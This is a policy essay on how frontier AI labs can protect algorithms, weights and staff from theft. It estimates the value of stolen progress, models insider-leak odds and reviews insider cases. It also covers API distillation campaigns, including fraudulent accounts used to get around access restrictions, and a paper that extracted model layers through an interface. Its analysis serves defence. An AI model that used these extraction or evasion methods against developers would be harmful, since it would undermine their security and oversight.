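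The last column of the table gives the extra effective computing power a developer would gain by stealing four months of progress. If efficiency grows g-fold in a year, it grows by a factor of g^(1/3) in four months.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Gain from four months' progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 41% |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5 times | 65% |
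| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 28% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, based on models' capabilities | 4 to 5 times, with a margin of error from 1 to 10 | 59% to 71% |
| Epoch AI | 10 times, with an 80% chance of being between 2 and 50 | 115% |

All of these numbers are shaky. Developers rarely publish how much computing they used, and models can do well on a benchmark without doing as well at real work. Parker Whitfill argued that the 2024 paper wrongly treats all laboratories as equally efficient, which could bias its estimate of the growth rate substantially in either direction. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the paper, accepts that this objection is potentially devastating.

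A thief who already has several good methods may gain less from another one than its inventor did. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the innovations made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped. Together they made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, well below the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

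The large gains came from innovations that work better at larger scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and concluded that 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its data.

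The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, so this is a very long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, effective computing power is better written as E = A(C) × C, where A, the value of a method, depends on C, the amount of computing its user has. A state with large data centres would then gain even more from stealing the best methods than the simpler formula implies, and a small group would gain less.

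It can be hard to decide which algorithms to protect, because some are only useful at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several well-known advances on a small model and found that the ones that depend on scale either had no effect or made the model slightly worse. A laboratory might therefore not know that it has a valuable secret until it has paid for a large experiment, and a rival who hears about the idea and tests it on a small model may discard it. The results of large experiments, including the failures, may deserve more protection than the ideas.

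Better data may matter more than clever formulas. Epoch AI thinks a good part of what people call algorithmic progress comes from filtering data well and generating new data for the skills a model needs. If so, that helps planners, because a data pipeline is easier to guard than a one-line trick.

Computing power may matter more than algorithms, whether secret or shared. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to computing power. The top model at the end of that period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power in training as the top model at the start, while methods shared across the industry made that computing power only 7.5 times more effective.

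The study did find that some companies have private advantages, mostly in building small, efficient models. Small developers would have needed 60 times as much computing to match Microsoft's models. The estimated advantage for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is roughly 9 to 13 times, but these estimates are so uncertain that there may be no advantage. The figures for leading closed models rely partly on outside guesses about how the companies trained them, and the study leaves out reasoning models, where secret methods may have mattered most.

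A rival that cannot buy enough chips would still want better methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Such companies can't match a 5,000-fold increase in computing, so more efficient methods are one of the few ways they can compete.

Most of this evidence ends by early 2025, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that these predictions had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new methods and how much from extra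 computing. If new methods explain much of the speed-up, four months of OpenAI's know-how could now be worth considerably more than most of the estimates imply.

### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding algorithms first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote to the company's board after the 2023 break-in to warn that its security was too weak. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that algorithmic secrets needed protection years before weights did. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would be of little use to China without the recipe used to make it. But laboratories were already inventing the methods for much more powerful systems, and a rival who stole those could use them for years.

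Aschenbrenner estimated that American laboratories' secrets could be worth as much to them as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. The US government was accepting large costs to American companies to limit China's access to chips, and these limits might make computing three times more expensive for Chinese laboratories. He therefore saw little sense in letting equally valuable algorithms leak.

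That estimate depends heavily on how long the secrets last. At Aschenbrenner's assumed rate of progress, about threefold a year, a tenfold advantage takes roughly two years to build and a hundredfold advantage takes four. If rivals match each method within four months, the advantage never exceeds about 1.4 times, or about 2.2 times at Epoch AI's faster rate. Aschenbrenner did expect American laboratories to be years ahead, as long as they could keep their secrets.

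Reasoning models were an early test of that expectation. *Situational Awareness* had named reinforcement learning, the approach behind them, as one of the breakthroughs the United States still had a chance to deny China. DeepSeek published a working version about seven months after the essays appeared. There is no public evidence that it stole the method. Rivals can learn a lot legally by hiring a laboratory's former staff, studying its products and noticing which achievements it advertises. Pachocki (2026) admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that even OpenAI's record of its models' progress gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

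Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that the rivals caught up because security was poor. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom *Situational Awareness* quotes, assumed that Chinese spies were getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. If he was right, better security would slow China down a lot, but it's impossible to tell from public evidence what rivals discovered themselves and what they may have stolen.

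The essays also argue that secrecy is practical. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a trading firm uses its strategy in private, whereas an AI laboratory sells a product that millions of people can examine. Before it releases a model, the laboratory is in a position much more like the trading firm's.

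### When secrecy is worth the slowdown

Aschenbrenner also argued that security would be worth the lost productivity. If it slowed every American laboratory by 10%, the country would still keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, whereas without security it would keep none because spies would immediately take everything.

This assumes that China would make no progress of its own. A simple model can relax that assumption. Let s be the fraction by which security slows the leader, and let r be the rival's speed without theft, as a fraction of the leader's normal speed. The rival's progress includes its own discoveries and whatever it learns from hiring and hints. With perfect secrecy, the leader's advantage changes over T years by:

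change in lead = (1 − s − r) × T

If the leader keeps nothing secret and the rival copies everything, the lead stays equal to the time copying takes. Secrecy therefore widens the lead only if s + r is less than 1.

| Slowdown from security (s) | Rival's own speed (r) | Change in the lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Grows by about 22 months |
| 10% | 80% | Grows by about 4 months |
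| 30% | 80% | Shrinks by about 4 months |

Even burdensome security is worthwhile if rivals would be slow without theft, but only light security makes sense if they would be nearly as fast as the leader. Secrecy is never perfect, which would reduce the actual gains. But even a small gain may be worthwhile if a few extra months would let a laboratory test a dangerous system properly. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, while a lead of a month or two would not.

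The model is also a reason to protect some insights more strictly than others. ISL2 adds little burden, so a laboratory could apply it to all of its unpublished methods. The slower procedures of ISL3 suit a short list better, such as the results of the largest experiments, the main data pipeline and any new approach that a product has not yet revealed. Once a rival publishes an equivalent method, the laboratory can take its own off the list and let its researchers talk freely about it again.

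ISL4 and ISL5 are harder to justify if the aim is to protect methods alone. The secure buildings and staff checks can take years to arrange, and by then most of today's secrets will be out of date. They would also protect later secrets, which could justify them if a state is stealing each new method as it appears. But a laboratory would need good reason to think that its rivals could not keep up without stealing.

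Aschenbrenner's order of priority also depended on timing. He considered protecting weights less urgent in 2024, but warned that stolen weights would become extremely dangerous once AI could do AI research. On Anthropic's timetable, that could be as soon as early 2027, so by his reasoning, protecting weights should no longer be delayed.

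## Which people need protection, and at what cost?

Even if a laboratory keeps its methods secret, its researchers remember some of them. Those researchers are worth protecting, and a spy service may also see them as the easiest way into the programme. Strict staff checks could reduce this risk, but they could also exclude or drive away some of the people an AI programme most needs, many of whom come from abroad and could work elsewhere.

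### Who counts as a high-value person

A person can rank high for protection because of what they know, what they can open or approve, or how hard they would be to replace. A chief scientist might score highly on all three, but most people don't, as these invented employees illustrate.

| Person | What they know | What they can open or approve | How hard they are to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher on the next model | Most of the training recipe, including what failed | Training code, but not the weights of finished models | Very hard |
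| Administrator of the servers that hold the weights | Little about training methods | Possibly every file on the servers | Fairly easy |
| Executive who approves copies of the weights | Plans and deals, but few technical details | Any full copy, with other approvers | Hard, though a deputy can approve copies |
| Night cleaner in the research offices | Almost nothing | Rooms where researchers talk and leave notes | Easy |

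Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who needs protection. A laboratory that protected only its best-paid staff would probably cover the researcher and the executive but miss the administrator, who could do as much damage as either.

A researcher's access is the easiest thing for the laboratory to change, because it can remove a permission or require a second person's approval. It can't remove what the researcher knows, although that knowledge loses value as methods go out of date. It can make the researcher easier to replace by teaching a colleague the same work, but then a second person knows the secret.

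Protecting people is also different from protecting the programme against them. Employees may need help against recruiters, blackmail, surveillance or violence, while the programme needs to detect an employee who starts copying files. Two-person approval helps protect both the employees and the programme.

Other measures conflict with each other. Suppose a foreign official hints to a researcher that relatives at home will suffer unless the researcher helps. The laboratory needs to know at once, but if it suspends the access of everyone who reports such an approach, the next person will probably keep quiet.

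### The chance that someone is already leaking

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) tried to quantify the problem for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Dean defines privileged-access employees as those with authorised access to more than 10% of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days. That threshold is about two-thirds of a page of text. Compromised employees are those in this group who are actively leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion.

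This definition is mostly about knowledge, so it would leave out the server administrator in the table, who can copy the weights but never reads the research notes. A researcher who resigns also drops out of the group after about a month, even though a rival might still pay well for what they know.

Dean starts by assuming that roughly 0.5% of privileged-access employees at the leading American company are compromised. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is:

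chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses Dean's 0.5%, along with a lower and a higher rate for comparison.

| People with access | Expected number compromised at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 0.1% | Chance of at least one at 0.5% | Chance of at least one at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 18% |

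At Dean's rate of one compromised person in 200, a laboratory that shares its best methods with 1,000 people should assume that at least one of them is leaking. With 200 people, a leak is still more likely than not. To get the chance down to 10%, the laboratory would have to limit access to about 20 people, or keep all 1,000 and vet them so well that only about one in 9,500 was compromised. Vetting is very unlikely to be that good, so the number of people with access matters a lot.

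Compromises are probably not independent, because one spy may recruit another. If compromised employees always came in pairs, 200 people would amount to 100 pairs, and the chance of having any spies would fall from 63% to 39%. But a laboratory with any spies would have at least two, which is much worse for two-person approval. If approvers are compromised independently at a rate of 0.5%, the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is one in 40,000. That figure is of little use if a spy service targets the second approver because it already controls the first.

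Shortening the list may also raise the rate among those who remain, because they are the people a spy service most wants. Dean allows for this by assuming that tighter controls roughly offset the spies' greater effort.

### How good is the 0.5% figure?

The figure is an informed guess. Dean describes it as roughly consistent with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project, which was about five people. If the true number had been three, the chance of at least one spy among 200 people would be 45%. If it had been eight, the chance would be 80%. Spies' motives and the number of people a foreign intelligence service can reach may also have changed since the 1940s.

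In Dean's forecast, the leading American company gives privileged access to about 1,000 people in 2024 and 2,000 through 2026, then cuts the number to 200 in 2027 and to around 100 by the end of that year. It can make these cuts because AI has taken over much of the research by then. The share of these people who are compromised peaks at 1% in 2026, which would mean about 20 people leaking at one company.

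By December 2026, the public record contained nothing like what the forecast describes, and no court had upheld a conviction for spying for a foreign state at a leading American AI laboratory. But successful spies don't appear in court records, so this is weak evidence against the forecast.

Dean forecast that China would stay about six months behind the United States until it stole an American model's weights in early 2027. By late 2026, estimates put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind, with no publicly confirmed theft of weights. China could have caught up through its own research, legal hiring, distillation or undetected spying. If it did so mostly through research and legal hiring, stricter controls on insiders would protect less of the American lead than the forecast implies.

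The large staff cuts were not due until 2027, and no leading laboratory has publicly announced cuts on that scale. Dean also thought that fairly amateur attempts, such as bribing an office cleaner with $5,000, might be enough to steal important insights. An arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 made that seem more plausible.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired the engineer.

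The criminal complaint against the engineer, as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that office cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer had no authority to use it. The complaint also alleges that the engineer used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. After finding the device, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded the engineer checking behind the television.

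The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison. Prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets out of the country for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked the tickets. The defence said the member of the military was a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem.

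A judge first held the engineer without bail as a flight risk, then on 24 November allowed release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had by then admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete. The trial was due to begin in January 2027.

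The device bypassed most of the protections for weights and code, regardless of who planted it or why. OpenAI reported no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. But executives might discuss a new training approach, a planned acquisition or a security weakness in such a room, and a microphone could record them without anyone needing a password. The room had no camera when the device was planted. A camera at the door and regular searches for devices would be cheap compared with most of the measures in RAND's higher security levels.

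### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The best-documented case of an insider stealing AI secrets is that of Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the total to more than 1,000. The files covered the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models.

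The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding copied material into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make Ding appear to be at work when he was in China.

During this period a Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another company in China to train large models. Google's investigators questioned Ding in December 2023. In a signed statement, Ding reported having deleted any company material but did not mention the earlier uploads. Days later Google discovered that Ding had appeared publicly in Beijing as chief executive of the new company, and only then cut off Ding's network access and searched its logs, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted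 of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*. The uploads had begun about 19 months earlier.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stand, and Ding is appealing.

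On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

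The sentence is short compared with what the files might have been worth to a competitor. However, Ding's lawyers said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Ding took thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies over a year. A more careful thief with a spy service's help might well have avoided a public appearance in Beijing.

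Better controls on copying would have helped Google, as would asking staff about outside jobs and checking the answers. Neither measure depends on an employee's nationality. But controls on copying can't stop someone from photographing a screen. In a separate case in California, the Justice Department alleges that an engineer used a phone to take about 24 photographs of another defendant's work computer screen the night before they both travelled to Iran.

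### Staff who leave for a rival

A rival that wants to know how a laboratory trains its models can hire someone who knows. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. For the price of one such bonus, a spy service could run ten operations of the kind RAND classes as OC4, at $10 million each.

The law forbids departing employees from taking files or disclosing trade secrets, but lets them use their general skill and experience in a new job. When a researcher remembers that a certain approach failed, it is hard to say whether that knowledge is a trade secret or general experience. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, enforces almost no agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

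Some companies have gone to court. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot around the time they sold about $7 million in company stock and accepted a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's first complaint against OpenAI, which alleged little wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI file a revised one.

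Suits like these may deter people from copying files on their last day, but they do little to protect what people remember. A paid break between jobs could help more. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts in Britain that stop some staff from joining competitors for up to a year. Rivals have matched leading AI methods within about a year, so much of what a researcher knew would be out of date by the end of such a break. But the company pays a full salary for no work, and some good candidates will refuse to sign.

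Keeping people content may be the cheapest protection. A researcher who feels fairly treated is less likely to leave, and probably less likely to listen to a foreign recruiter. This is one reason to be careful with security rules that make work miserable.

### Threats against executives

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate alight. Shortly afterwards, police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. The authorities allege that he had written about AI's purported risk to humanity and travelled to the city intending to kill Altman (OPB, 2026, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*). Court documents mention a list of other AI executives (2 News, 2026, *OpenAI Fire Arrest*). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces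 federal charges (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*).

Ranking people by what they know would be a misleading way to decide who needs physical protection. Physical attackers pick famous targets, so a chief executive may need guards at home while a little-known researcher with more valuable knowledge doesn't. The researcher is more likely to get a friendly message from a fake recruiter.

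Executives can also be targets for intelligence services. If a chief executive were suspected of having an affair with a foreign agent, the suspicion could disrupt the company even if it were wrong. Most insider programmes are poorly prepared for such a case, because junior security staff are in a weak position to question the person who runs the company.

### China's limits on travel

China has tried to protect its AI experts partly by restricting their travel abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand their passports to the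 company's owner. The number of people covered by such rules is not publicly known.

Limits like these protect experts from foreign recruiters and protect the programme from losing experts who might want to leave. But researchers who can't travel miss conferences and informal conversations with foreign colleagues, and a talented student might avoid a job that means giving up a passport. A democratic country would struggle to impose similar rules on private employees, but a laboratory could get some of the benefit by lending travellers clean laptops and briefing them on how recruiters work.

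### What earlier scrutiny did to American science

The best evidence on the harms of strict scrutiny comes from American universities. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and technology theft, from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021. Only about a quarter included charges under the main law against trade secret theft and economic espionage, and nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

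Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used the institutions named on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists of Chinese origin, and found a steady increase in moves from the United States back to China. They also surveyed about 1,300 such scientists who held tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. In the version published in 2023, 42% of respondents were afraid to conduct research, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had previously won federal grants now avoided applying for them.

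Those are large numbers, but thinking about leaving is very different from leaving. Scientists who were worried may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The China Initiative can't explain the whole increase in moves to China, because the increase began before 2018 and Chinese universities were becoming richer and better over the same years.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, ran its own investigations into undisclosed foreign ties. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 81% of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs. A 2024 paper by Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had previously collaborated with researchers in China with similar scientists who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, the productivity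 of those with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others. This comparison is stronger evidence than a survey because it measures output, but it can't fully separate the effect of the investigations from that of the pandemic, which disrupted work with China more than work with some other countries.

Both studies are about universities. An AI company pays far more, doesn't depend on federal grants and can offer computing power that few other employers have, so its staff might accept more scrutiny than academics would. But they also have more choice of where to go.

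### How many leading researchers come from abroad

Foreign researchers make up a large share of AI talent in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a proxy for where they came from. Of those working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some may have been born in America and studied abroad, or been born abroad and studied in America, but a rule limiting important work to people from the United States would still exclude many of the best researchers. Requiring government clearances could have much the same effect.

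Most of these researchers have stayed so far, even during a period of heavy scrutiny. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 were still at American institutions. It is harder to know how many others never came.

A rival can also gain from people who leave. Zegart and Johnston, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found in 2025 that about a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had spent time at American institutions. But more than half had never studied or worked outside China, so keeping every Chinese researcher in America would not have prevented DeepSeek's success.

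### How strict should vetting be?

The best argument for strict vetting is the number of staff who are likely to be compromised. If the rate is about 0.5% among staff with privileged access, a laboratory that trusts 1,000 people with its methods has almost certainly hired someone who leaks. Access controls don't help much against a researcher who legitimately knows the secret, so the company needs some way to judge whether that person can be trusted. Ding's case also suggests that employers miss obvious warning signs, such as his outside company, and the law did little to deter his theft.

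Because so few employees leak, even a very accurate vetting process would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose five of 1,000 employees are leaking, and the process catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 5% of honest employees. It would catch four leakers and flag about 50 honest employees, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be innocent. A company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 50 honest researchers, some to its competitors, and still have one leaker. If most of those flagged were Chinese, their Chinese colleagues would certainly notice.

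Driving people away can slow the leading country and may also speed up its rival. In the earlier model of a lead, security that slowed the leader by 10% was still slightly worthwhile against a rival working at 80% of the leader's original speed. If harsh vetting raised those figures to 15% and 85%, the lead would not grow.

Vetting is easier to justify for a short list of people. If the company vetted only the 20 people who can approve copies of the weights or who know the whole training recipe, the same process would wrongly flag about one of them. The company could investigate that person properly instead of dismissing them, and could pay everyone on the list well for the intrusion. For other staff, it could rely mainly on limiting each person's access and on conduct rules that apply equally to all employees, such as declaring outside jobs and reporting approaches from strangers.

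Nationality is a poor substitute for such checks. It may be relevant, since a government can put pressure on relatives who live under its control. But if one in 200 people is compromised, excluding a whole nationality turns away 199 honest people for each spy. The rate in that group would have to be many times higher to justify the exclusion. A foreign intelligence service could also respond by recruiting an American.

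## How much do commercial products give away?

A laboratory has much less control over who uses its products than over whom it hires. A company that sells access to a chatbot lets strangers question the model, and some of them work for its competitors. It can't keep the product secret without losing the income that pays for the next model.

Some of them already use that access for distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide to copy Google's models this way during 2025. The group did not see the state hacking teams it tracks directly attack frontier models that year.

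### What customers can learn

A product's behaviour is the most valuable thing it reveals. Competitors can learn from it that a new approach works, as they did from OpenAI's reasoning models, and they can save the model's answers as training material. These answers are much more useful for training if they include the model's reasoning.

A model's speed puts a rough upper limit on its size. To produce each token, a model's hardware has to read the weights it is using from memory. If the hardware reads B bytes a second and the model produces v tokens a second, the weights in use for each token can take up at most:

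size = B / v

Hardware that reads 20 terabytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second can use at most 200 gigabytes of weights per token. But outsiders have to guess the read speed, and developers use shortcuts that make the estimate unreliable, such as having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check.

Prices are an even weaker guide to a model's size. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4. Fable costs 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4 but is almost certainly not 57 times as large, because the price also includes whatever profit the company thinks it can make.

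Customers don't normally get any of the weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes a small exception, in which Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the interface that OpenAI offers to developers. OpenAI then changed the interface.

A product also reveals almost nothing about failed experiments. A competitor can see that a model writes good code, but not which approaches its developers tried first without success, so the competitor may have to repeat the same failed experiments.

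### How distillation works

During distillation, a "student" model sees a question x and the answer y that its "teacher" gave, and training adjusts the student's weights to make that answer more likely. Over many pairs, it minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(y | x)

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. This is cheaper than learning by trial and error because the student doesn't have to find a good answer first.

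Laboratories routinely make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models by training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the leading American developers belong, explains that an authorised student can also learn from the teacher's internal probabilities, whereas an outsider usually has only the finished text. The outsider's results depend partly on how many answers it can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

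Unauthorised copying is hard to spot because each request looks normal. A customer who asks for a careful solution to a maths problem could be a student, a teacher or a competitor's data team.

Collecting the answers is also fairly cheap. At Fable's list price, the output for 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $7.5 million, compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. Charging more would therefore do little to stop competitors, even those who pay for access.

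### The accusations of 2026

Three American companies made accusations within two weeks in February 2026. One of them, Google, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's full reasoning.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories in a memo to a House committee, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also wrote in the memo, as quoted by The News, that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests to get around its restrictions. The quoted passages describe methods but don't give the number of accounts or queries.

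Anthropic has published the most numbers. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was accusing seven Chinese laboratories.

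| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek together |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February | Over 3.4 million | Included above |
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February | Over 150,000 | Included above |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
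| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 in use at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The other two laboratories on the September list allegedly used middlemen. SenseTime is said to have bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax to have run a reselling service through a shell company. Even if a laboratory bans every account a competitor opens, the competitor can still get the answers given to other people.

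The accused companies have said very little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba had no comment in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. China's Commerce Ministry did respond after American officials accused Moonshot in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is common in both countries. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models or open ones.

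Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data that matched senior staff at the laboratories, and reports from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and uses the accusations to argue for export controls. It has faced complaints about its own training data too, and paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). I still take the accusations seriously, because three competing companies and several US agencies have described similar activity.

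### What the US government did

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026) and promised that the government would share intelligence with American laboratories. The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

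The administration was slower to punish anyone. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other companies to a trade blacklist, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Fable. In the same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), it defended open models and "legitimate" distillation, which would let it act against particular companies without restricting a technique that American businesses use.

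On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and alleged that Moonshot copied 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They judged that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment, while a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

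The United States blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in November, and CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) connects the blacklisting to a case about Nvidia chips.

### How much ability gets copied?

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the accused companies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The exchange counts are a poor substitute because Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its own systems, and a developer may discard most of the answers it collects.

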